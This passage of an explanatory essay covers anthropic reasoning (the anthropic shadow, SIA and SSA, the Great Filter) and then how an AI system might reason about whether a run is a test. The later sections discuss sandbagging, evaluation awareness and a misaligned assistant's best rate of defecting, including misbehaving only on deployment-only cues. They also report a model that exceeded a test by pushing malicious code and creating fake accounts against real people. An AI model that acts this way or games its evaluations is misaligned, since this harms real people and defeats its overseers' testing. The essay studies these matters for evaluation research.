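
Ćirković and colleagues apply this to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle accelerators are safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years at higher energies than accelerators can reach, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this shouldn't reassure us, because we could only have found that the Earth survived.

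The bias is smaller when we have evidence from elsewhere, such as explosions in distant galaxies. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among human-made risks, but note that deep history rarely provides statistics about such risks anyway.

### Survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 1/11 but denies that the record is misleading. The calculation applies to someone who knows that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 and wants to work out how often eruptions happened. We instead know how often they happened and want to estimate the chance.

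Suppose that geologists study 11 periods and find one eruption, which humanity survived. If the chance of an eruption in each period is p, the probability of this record is:

11 × p × Q × (1 − p)¹⁰

Q doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when we compare two values of p. The record favours p = 1/11 over p = 1/2 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if eruptions were harmless.

We can also reach this result in two steps. The chance of getting through 11 periods without a fatal eruption is about 39% if p is 1/11 but only 0.14% if p is 1/2, so survival favours the lower value by about 281 to 1. Survivors should expect to find about one eruption in their past if p is 1/2, and about a tenth of an eruption if p is 1/11, so finding one favours the higher value by about 3.9 to 1. Dividing 281 by 3.9 again gives about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower value. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues consider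 only the step that favours the higher value, which would be like reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

A more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* itself supports Thomas. In it, observers have survived k disasters in N opportunities, each of which had an unknown chance α of producing one. If they start with a uniform prior, their credence in each value of α is proportional to αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Their credence is highest when α is k/N, the frequency they observe.

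If Q is zero, survivors will always find that no such disaster has happened. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails a thousand times in a row. The chance of heads is probably a little above zero, so an estimate of zero would be too low, but we should still be confident that the chance is small.

### Nets, centenarians and Martians

Thomas suggests that misleading analogies make the shadow seem plausible. Someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net learns little about small fish. But if she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh is evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still couldn't have caught any. So the fact that she couldn't have caught small fish doesn't determine what she can learn from her catch.

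Another tempting analogy is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced a danger. In Thomas's example, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he chose people who had already lived to 100. If he had randomly chosen ten young people who followed it and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

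Neither group matches our position exactly, so Thomas introduces two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. Mars has no extinction risk, so Jill would exist even if an eruption had ended life on Earth. She studies Earth's history and should conclude that eruptions are about as common as the record suggests. Jack knows the same history, and both know that Jack and Jill exist. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas argues that this difference has no bearing on the chance of an eruption, so Jack should agree with Jill. Walleghem argues similarly that Beauty should agree with the Prince.

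Someone could still insist that a person should never be surprised to exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that Toby Crisford wrote before Thomas's paper, tests this idea with Russian roulette. You pick at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pull the trigger and survive. If you had learned nothing from surviving about which gun you held, you would be willing to switch guns for the next round in return for a trivial reward. But people who switch have only about a 0.1% chance of surviving both rounds, while people who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance.

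Thomas finds a similar mistake in a 2019 estimate of the natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, which supports an extinction rate of 10⁻⁸ per year over one of 7 × 10⁻⁵ by about a million to one. But if a species needed 200,000 years to become able to study its past, every species that studied its past would find that it had survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues correct for this by taking it as given that humans would reach this stage. In the extreme case where we have only just reached it, our survival no longer favors the lower rate. Thomas replies that reaching this stage is evidence of a low extinction rate, and that including this evidence restores the full factor of a million.

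Thomas assumes that Jill should match her credences to the known chances even when eruptions affect how many people exist. Someone who accepts SSA would reject this, so we need to know how much the answer depends on the choice of rule.

### A yearly risk of one half or one tenth

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, and that each has a prior of 1/2. You have survived three years and are now in the fourth. The chance of surviving that long is 0.125 under the higher risk and 0.729 under the lower one. Ordinary updating gives:

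P(higher risk | survived) = 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729) ≈ 0.15

SIA gives the same answer. If the population stays the same every year until extinction, the expected number of people in your situation, those alive in the fourth year, is proportional to the chance of surviving three years.

For SSA, let the reference class be everyone who ever lives on your planet, and suppose that the same risk returns every year until extinction. If people last n years in total, a fraction 1/n of them live in the fourth year, provided that n is at least four. Averaging over all possible lengths, the chance that a random person lives in the fourth year is about 0.0265 under the higher risk and 0.0838 under the lower one. This gives:

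P(higher risk | fourth year) = 0.0265 / (0.0265 + 0.0838) ≈ 0.24

The Doomsday argument, which favours a shorter future, raises the credence above 15%. But survival still counts as evidence, as we can see by comparing the credences in the first and fourth years. In the table, "many planets" means a vast number of planets, all with the same yearly risk.

| Rule and reference class | Credence in the higher risk, first year | Fourth year |
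|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 50% | 15% |
| SIA | 50% | 15% |
| SSA, everyone on one planet | 73% | 24% |
| SSA, everyone on many planets | 83% | 46% |
| SSA, only people in the same year on many planets | 50% | 50% |

In the fourth row, the credence ends near 50% only because it started at 83%. Three years of survival divide the odds of the higher risk by about 5.8, just as in ordinary updating. If half the planets had the higher risk and half the lower, SSA with everyone in the reference class would give 15% in the fourth year too.

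Survival makes a difference in every row except the last. There, so many planets exist that some people are certain to reach the fourth year under either risk, and the reference class contains nobody else. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that the shadow occurs only when there are a great many planets and the class is very narrow. It is also unclear how to define the class outside a simple model. People at "the same point" in history could be those who live equally long after their planet formed, after life began or after their species developed language.

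Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* criticises a popular form of the argument, according to which we can learn nothing about how dangerous the Cold War was from having survived it without a nuclear war. The table shows why that is wrong under most versions of SSA. A follower of SSA may start out more pessimistic than other people, but should still become less pessimistic as the years pass.

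### What can we learn from AI's record?

Our survival is therefore some evidence that AI has not been extremely dangerous so far, but the evidence is weak because the record is short. Suppose that AI systems capable of causing extinction have existed for four years. Surviving those years favours a yearly extinction risk of 0.01% over one of 1% by only about 1.04 to 1, and over one of 50% by about 16 to 1. We can use the record to argue against very large risks, but not to distinguish a small risk from a negligible one.

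These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same. That may be reasonable for asteroids, but AI systems change quickly. If today's systems are too weak to kill everyone, surviving them is no evidence about how later, more capable systems would behave.

Observation selection has little effect on the record of accidents that people can survive. If an AI agent deletes a company's files or helps a criminal break into a bank, people will be there to report it. The reports may be incomplete because companies hide their mistakes or nobody notices the cause, but not because the accidents killed all the witnesses. Even the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* gives almost no correction here. If P is 1/2 and humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving the accident, the factor is only 1.0005.

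Some accidents could have killed everyone but didn't. If each of five such accidents had the same chance β of being fatal, the probability of surviving all five is (1 − β)⁵. This is about 0.95 if β is 1% and 0.03 if β is 50%, so surviving all five favours a β of 1% over 50% by about 30 to 1. A long list of such near misses would be evidence that they are common but seldom fatal, but it would not show that this will remain true if AI systems become more capable.

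### Karlin's prediction

Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies the idea of an anthropic shadow to the future. The essay assumes that people may soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that it will be dangerous and hard to align with human interests. Worlds that survive AGI would contain far more observer-moments than worlds that don't, because they last longer and may simulate their own history. Karlin infers that we probably live in a world that survives.

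If AGI is usually fatal, one way to survive is for something to delay it. Karlin therefore thinks we should seriously consider that a catastrophe short of extinction may happen by the early 2030s. It could be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips, or a biological attack linked to AI that makes people everywhere reject the technology.

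Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI kills everyone, a 15% chance that people build it safely and a 5% chance that a catastrophe delays it. If our existence ruled out extinction, the chance of a delaying catastrophe would rise to 25%. But it doesn't, because people in our situation exist before AGI in all three cases, so SIA leaves the probabilities unchanged. SSA, with future people in the reference class, makes extinction more likely, whereas Karlin needs it to be less likely.

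Simulations could support Karlin's argument. If surviving worlds simulate their past, they contain more people in our situation, so SIA would favour them. But the argument would then rest on assumptions about conscious simulations, and we should also conclude that we are probably simulated. Karlin mentions simulations, but the essay's conclusion seems to depend on them more than its talk of an anthropic shadow suggests.

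The commenter Ape in the coat compares the argument to believing that God-given souls protect our civilization from extinction. Another commenter, avturchin, objects that the delay would be too short even if Karlin's sampling assumption were correct. Karlin estimates that a conventional war might delay AGI by five years, but avturchin thinks the delay would have to last about 1,000 years, with civilization near its present level, to add enough observers.

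Karlin acknowledges that the argument fails if the sampling assumption is false, and that it doesn't matter if AGI is many decades away. AGI might also align itself. Karlin also discusses military and political reasons to expect a war over Taiwan, which readers can assess without a theory of observers.

### Is the Great Filter ahead of us?

Another possible source of evidence about AI is that no civilization seems to have spread across our part of the universe, despite the enormous number of stars. Hanson calls whatever prevents such spread the Great Filter. It could be behind us, for example if life rarely begins, or ahead of us, if civilizations at our stage usually destroy themselves or cannot leave their planets.

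Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that SIA favours a filter ahead of us. Suppose only one star in 10²⁰ produces a civilization that spreads, and consider two explanations.

| Filter | Stars that produce a civilization at our stage | Civilizations at our stage that spread |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 in 10²⁰ | Nearly all |
| Late | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁰ |

Both explanations make spreading civilizations equally rare, but the late filter allows 10¹⁰ times as many civilizations at our stage, so SIA favours the late filter by that factor. Someone who initially thought an early filter was a million times as likely would end up favouring the late filter by 10,000 to 1.

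Grace's *SIA says AI is no big threat* argues against AI as the late filter, though it might seem an obvious candidate. An AI powerful enough to escape human control might reshape everything within reach, and would then spread across space in place of the civilization that built it. If we are about to create such an AI, our star is about to pass the whole filter, so the filter must be behind us. SIA counts against this scenario as strongly as it favours a late filter.

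Grace's argument is less reassuring than its title, because it also makes peaceful colonization of space less likely and implies that something other than AI stops civilizations like ours. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, which summarises Grace's thesis, argues that SIA, FNC and SSA all tend to make large filters ahead of us more likely, including those that would cause extinction. Under SSA, the conclusion about AI depends on the reference class. We should expect an AI that fills the universe if the class includes only humans, because such an AI could keep the number of future humans small, but not if the class also includes AI minds.

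Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that superintelligent AI is itself the filter. It would destroy civilizations before they could settle securely on several planets, so they would typically last less than 200 years. To explain the empty sky, however, AI would also have to stop or destroy itself in almost every case. Grace's argument doesn't exclude this, because it counts only against AI that kills people and then spreads.

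The forum post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* reaches its conclusion without using SIA. If AI could easily colonize the universe, the filter must come before civilizations can build such an AI. We may be close to building one, so the filter must be behind us unless AI is hard. The rapid progress of AI makes it less plausible that AI is hard, although software that can do most intellectual work might still be unable to cross the space between stars.

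Shulman and Bostrom doubt that Grace's argument tells us much about AI. Its strength depends on how likely we think other explanations of the empty sky are. Travel between stars may be practically impossible even for an advanced AI, or old civilizations may prevent newcomers from doing anything visible from far away. Neither explanation would make AI less dangerous on the planet where it was built.

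*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that the simulations SIA favours would be easier to create with advanced AI, so SIA also supports the view that such AI is possible. It also argues that if we are in a simulation, the empty sky we see may not match what exists outside it. Anyone who accepts SIA therefore can't use Grace's argument without explaining why they should ignore the simulations that SIA favours.

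### How little it takes to fill the universe

Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued in 1975 and 1980 that self-copying probes could have crossed our galaxy many times by now. They concluded from the absence of such probes that no other civilization in the galaxy had launched any. In June 2026, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* extended the argument to the whole universe. It models an "infection", meaning anything artificial that spreads between galaxies and leaves no room for new observers. An AI that turned every planet it reached into machinery would be one example.

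The model has only three quantities: how often infections start, how fast they spread and how early the first could begin. Suppose they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Half of the universe would be full by now if only one galaxy in a million had started an infection. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. If many civilizations had reached our stage, most of the universe would be full unless only a tiny fraction of them had released such an AI.

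Under SSA, finding ourselves in an uninfected region is little evidence about how much of the universe is full. Even if infections had filled 99.9% of it, everyone like us would live in what remained. SIA gives a more definite answer. Let λ be the rate at which infections start in each galaxy, and let k be a number that depends on their speed and starting time. The infected fraction today is 1 − e^(−kλ). If the rate at which observers arise is proportional to λ, then:

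number of observers ∝ λ × e^(−kλ)

This is greatest when kλ is 1, and about 63% of the universe is then infected. If λ were much lower, few civilizations would arise, and if it were much higher, infections would leave them little room.

SIA now seems to favour a universe where spreading AI exists, whereas Grace used it to argue against such AI. The disagreement comes from an assumption in the model, that a fixed share of civilizations start infections. Let c be the rate at which civilizations arise and r the share of them that start an infection, so that λ = rc. The formula becomes:

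number of observers ∝ c × e^(−krc)

For a given r, the best value of c is 1/(kr), so making r ten times smaller allows ten times as many observers. If r can vary, SIA favours values close to zero, as Grace argued.

According to the paper, infections are only one possible explanation of the empty sky, and its model leaves out details such as the limited lifetimes of stars. For someone who rejects SIA, the main constraint is on the product of r and c, so nearly every civilization that reaches our stage could go on to build an AI that spreads, as long as such civilizations are rare enough.

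## What should an AI system believe about whether it is being tested?

Developers can start the same AI model many times from the same state, sometimes to test it and sometimes to do real work for users. Beauty needs a drug to forget her other wakings, but the model has no memory of its earlier runs unless developers give it a record of them. If the runs look the same to the model, it is in Beauty's position, because it may know how many runs of each kind to expect but not which one it is in.

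*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives other reasons why an AI system might lack memories. A driving assistant that takes over when someone makes a serious mistake has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules may forbid it from storing information about her. A system might also run on many machines that don't share what they learn.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that an AI system receives its input as a stream of bits, so a tester can in principle make a simulated environment look exactly like the real one. They note that finding out we live in a simulation would force us to change our whole view of the world, whereas an AI system could already know how its developers test and deploy it, and be unsure only which run it is in.

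### Two rules for runs that look alike

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced two general rules for such cases in 1997. Both start from a set of points that the agent can't tell apart, such as Beauty's three possible wakings. Under generalised thirding:

credence in a point = probability of reaching it / expected number of visits to all points that look the same

Each of Beauty's possible wakings has a probability of 1/2, and she expects 1.5 wakings on average, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

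Generalised double halving gives credences to complete histories instead. If a history contains none of the points, its credence is zero. Otherwise:

credence in a history = its probability / probability of reaching at least one of the points

For Beauty, the denominator is 1 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday, so her credence in heads is 1/2 each time. Kovařík and his co-authors equate generalised thirding with SIA, and they equate generalised double halving with the version of SSA whose reference class contains only observers who share your exact evidence.

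Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the developer deploys a model for one run. If it lands tails, the developer first tests the model in nine runs that look exactly like deployment, then deploys it for one run whatever the results. The model knows all this. How confident should it be that the present run is the deployment?

The expected number of runs is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 10 = 5.5. There are eleven possible runs, each with a probability of 1/2, so a thirder gives each a credence of 1/11. Two of them are deployments:

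P(deployment) = 2/11 ≈ 0.18

A double halfer gives heads and tails 1/2 each, because at least one run happens either way. To get a credence for a single run, she also has to divide the 1/2 for tails among its ten runs. Cooper and colleagues have both halfers and thirders divide it evenly, which gives each tails run 1/20:

P(deployment) = 1/2 + 1/20 = 11/20 = 0.55

With n tests after tails, the thirder's credence is 2/(n + 2) and the double halfer's is 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)).

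| Tests after tails | Thirder's credence in deployment | Double halfer's credence in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 9 | 18% | 55% |
| 99 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.2% | 50.05% |

The double halfer's credence that a given run is not a test never falls below 1/2, because their credence in heads stays at 1/2 and no tests follow heads. A developer could make a thirder nearly certain that any given run was a test by promising enough tests after tails, just as the experimenter could make a thirder Beauty nearly certain of tails by promising enough wakings after tails.

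The rules disagree only because the model doesn't know whether any tests take place. If the developer always ran nine tests before a single deployment, the credence in deployment under both rules would be 1/10. If the developer always ran 1,000 tests and then deployed the model 10,000 times, it would be 10/11. A widely used model could therefore have good reason to think a run is real, even if its developers test it heavily.

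### When the runs differ

Real runs are rarely identical. Suppose the model can recognise eight of the nine tests. In a run it doesn't recognise, only one test remains possible, so the thirder's credence in deployment rises to 2/3 and the double halfer's to 3/4, as in the first row of the table. If the model can recognise all nine tests, any run it doesn't recognise must be the deployment.

The two rules would agree if the system could see its run number. Run 1 is the deployment after heads and a test after tails. There is exactly one run 1 either way, so on seeing that number, thirders and double halfers both give deployment a credence of 1/2. A follower of David Lewis would disagree, because before seeing the number she gives the heads run a credence of 1/2 and the first tails run 1/20. Conditioning on "run 1" then gives deployment a credence of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/20) = 10/11.

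A double halfer's credences also depend on differences between runs that have nothing to do with testing. Suppose each run, test or not, starts with one of a thousand equally likely prompts. The probability that the model sees a particular prompt at least once is 0.001 after heads and about 0.00996 after tails. Under generalised double halving, its credence in tails is then about 0.91 and its credence in deployment about 0.182, almost exactly the thirder's 2/11. The fly in Beauty's room had the same effect. The choice of rule therefore matters much less for a model whose prompts vary.

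A model can also learn from the absence of clues. Suppose half of the tests contain an obvious sign that they are tests, and this run has no such sign. The expected number of unmarked tests is 1/2 × 9 × 1/2 = 2.25, and the expected number of deployments is still 1, so the thirder's credence in deployment rises from 2/11 (about 18%) to 1/3.25 (about 31%). If instead half of the deployments were marked and none of the tests were, her credence in deployment on an unmarked run would fall to 10%.

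### Simulations inside simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* uses the uncertainty to help AI agents cooperate. Suppose two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

Before the agents choose, a device simulates their interaction and shows them the result. This doesn't help them cooperate if the simulated agents have no such device. Anyone who sees a simulation then knows she is real, so she has no reason to worry about how her choice will look to an agent outside the simulation, and she defects.

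Kovařík and his co-authors therefore give the simulated agents the device too, so that each simulation can contain another. To keep the nesting from going on forever, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not running the next simulation. Agents whose device doesn't run one must choose immediately. The other agents watch the simulations below them before choosing, but only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

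They prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game infinitely many times, with each round worth 99% as much as the one before. The innermost simulation finishes first and corresponds to the first round. The agents one level up have seen that round when they choose, and so on until the real agents make their choice in the last round. Only the last round counts, but nobody knows which round is last. If p is the chance that the device runs another simulation, the chance that round k is the last is:

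pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)

This is also the weight of round k in the infinitely repeated game, once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

Repetition makes cooperation possible because agents can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. An agent that has seen only cooperation should give a credence of 1% to being real. If it cooperates, the real payoff will be 3. If it defects, it gets 5 if it is real, but otherwise the agents above it will see what it did and the real payoff will be 1:

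0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04

The agent does better by cooperating. But the same threat can enforce unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten. Both agents always defecting is also an equilibrium.

The 1% figure is a self-locating credence, but it is the same under thirding and halving because an agent knows how many simulations it has watched by the time it chooses. In any one play of the game, at most one pair of agents chooses after watching exactly seven simulations. The expected number of visits to that point therefore equals the probability of reaching it at least once, so generalised thirding and generalised double halving have the same denominator. Under both, the credence that there are n more levels above is pⁿ(1 − p), however many simulations the agent has seen below. Numbering the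 runs removed the disagreement in the same way.

Lewis's approach is an exception, because it gives extra credence to histories in which the agent makes fewer choices. Kovařík and his co-authors illustrate this with an ordinary game in which nobody forgets anything. A fair coin decides whether the game lasts one round or two. In the first round, before the coin is tossed, a follower of Lewis gives only 1/3 credence to there being a second. The rules would also give different answers if agents had to consent to each simulation before learning how many there would be, because they might then make the same choice several times without knowing it.

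The result depends on agents being unable to tell a simulation from reality. That is easy to arrange in simple cases. For example, two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that takes a list of past donations and outputs a new donation. If the third party's computer is secure, neither program can detect whether its output will move real money. But if the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems to simulate them.

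### What can evaluators learn from a test?

Evaluators know which runs are tests, but they have to infer how the system will behave in other runs. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference can fail if the system understands its circumstances. The system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards, like the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. It might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a system might be sandbagging, tests can still establish a minimum level of ability, but not a maximum.

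In the main example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and deploys it for 10,000 tasks only if the tests reveal no insecure code. The company starts with a credence of 1/2 that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once deployed. How much a perfect score should reassure the company depends on what a misaligned assistant would do.

| If the assistant is misaligned, it | Chance that it passes every test | Credence that it is misaligned after a perfect score |
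|---|---|---|
| writes insecure code at random in 1% of runs | 0.004% | below 0.005% |
| can't recognise tests, and misbehaves at the rate that best serves its aims | 37% | 27% |
| recognises every test | 100% | 50% |

For the middle row, suppose the assistant gains 1 from each piece of insecure code it writes after deployment and nothing from anything else. If it misbehaves with probability q in every run, its expected gain is:

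(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × q × 10,000

This is greatest when q is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code in 10,000 tasks. Uncertainty about which runs are tests therefore gives the company a good chance of catching a misaligned system and limits the harm from one it misses. The best policy is the same whether the assistant is a thirder or a halfer, because it is calculated in advance, as with Beauty's bets.

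More tests would lower the best value of q, but the company could be wrong to rely on this. If some deployments contain a sign that could never appear in a test, a misaligned system that misbehaved only when it saw such a sign would pass any number of tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues also note that evaluators may overlook insecure code or mistake it for an honest error, whereas all three rows assume they always catch it.

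In each of these problems, the test changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. This is not an observation selection effect in Bostrom's sense, because the evaluators will be there to read the results whether the assistant passes or fails, and they could have found either. A net with a wide mesh misses small fish however they behave, whereas an assistant may behave differently because it is being tested. Evaluators can reduce this kind of bias by making tests more like deployment or by monitoring the system after release, but we have no similar way to correct for the fact that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where observers evolved.

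### Models that say they are being tested

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The 2025 paper reproduces an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The instructions for a biology test implied that a high score would prevent deployment. The model first planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that this seemed to be a test of ethical behaviour and answered correctly. Its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would have done if it had not suspected a test.

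A model's written output doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of six models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. The researchers looked in each model's internal activity for a signal that it was being evaluated, checked whether the model mentioned this, and altered the activity to see whether behaviour changed. The three measures did not match. In one family of models, the awareness was present before instruction training, increased during it, and then stayed stable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words.

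Evaluators have had mixed success in hiding their tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment. In the same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. AISI's tests of two Claude models that spring found no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, but AISI said it couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

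An incident in July 2026 raised the opposite worry, that a model may behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed and did no harm.

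In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The conclusion happened to be true in these runs, but it had been false in July. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

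The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model attacked just as often. This alone doesn't prove that it ignored evidence, because a tester could write the same words in a simulation, and a model that expected this would learn little from them. But all of its bad arguments favored the conclusion that targets were simulated. A model that was honestly uncertain should make some mistakes in both directions, so AISI's description of this as motivated reasoning seems fair.

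Even a well-founded belief that a run was probably a test would not have justified the attack. A thirder would assign a credence of 9/11 to a test and 2/11 to deployment. If attacking gains one unit of value in a test, it is a bad choice at these credences whenever the harm to a real person in deployment exceeds 4.5 units, and most people would put the harm far higher.

Newer models did better, but it is unclear why. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised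 that they were being evaluated. We have reason to expect the same improvement in real use only if it came from better training.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count bad behaviour as important evidence when a model has said its surroundings are simulated. This is reasonable, since the model may say the same thing when its surroundings are real, as Mythos 5 did in July. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test should be interpreted more cautiously, because we would expect it from both a safe model and a misaligned one trying to pass.

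### Does an AI system have credences at all?

The formula 2/(n + 2) describes what a thirder should believe, but it isn't evidence that any AI system believes it, or that AI systems have credences. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer claim only that their results hold for an agent if it behaves rationally. Similarly, the 2025 paper points out that a system can act strategically, as if it were trying to pass a test, without any reasoning behind it. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted digital organisms that replicated slowly, and checked their replication rate in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except in those episodes.

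A model that writes "this is probably a test" may not be reporting a credence. A credence should respond to evidence and guide action, and Mythos 5's statements about its targets often failed to predict what it did. The signals that researchers find inside models may be closer to beliefs, but a signal can distinguish tests from ordinary conversations without working like a probability. According to The Indian Express, AISI cautions that a model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish what drove its actions.

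Researchers could at least check whether a model's stated probabilities follow either rule. They could describe the coin toss to it with one, nine and 99 tests, and each time ask how likely the present run is to be the deployment. A thirder would answer 67%, 18% and 2%, and a double halfer 75%, 55% and 50.5%. But a language model has probably been trained on many discussions of Sleeping Beauty, so it might repeat a published answer that has no effect on how it treats its own situation. Researchers would learn more by giving the model a choice whose best option depends on whether the run is the deployment, and checking whether its choices change with the number of tests as its stated probabilities do.
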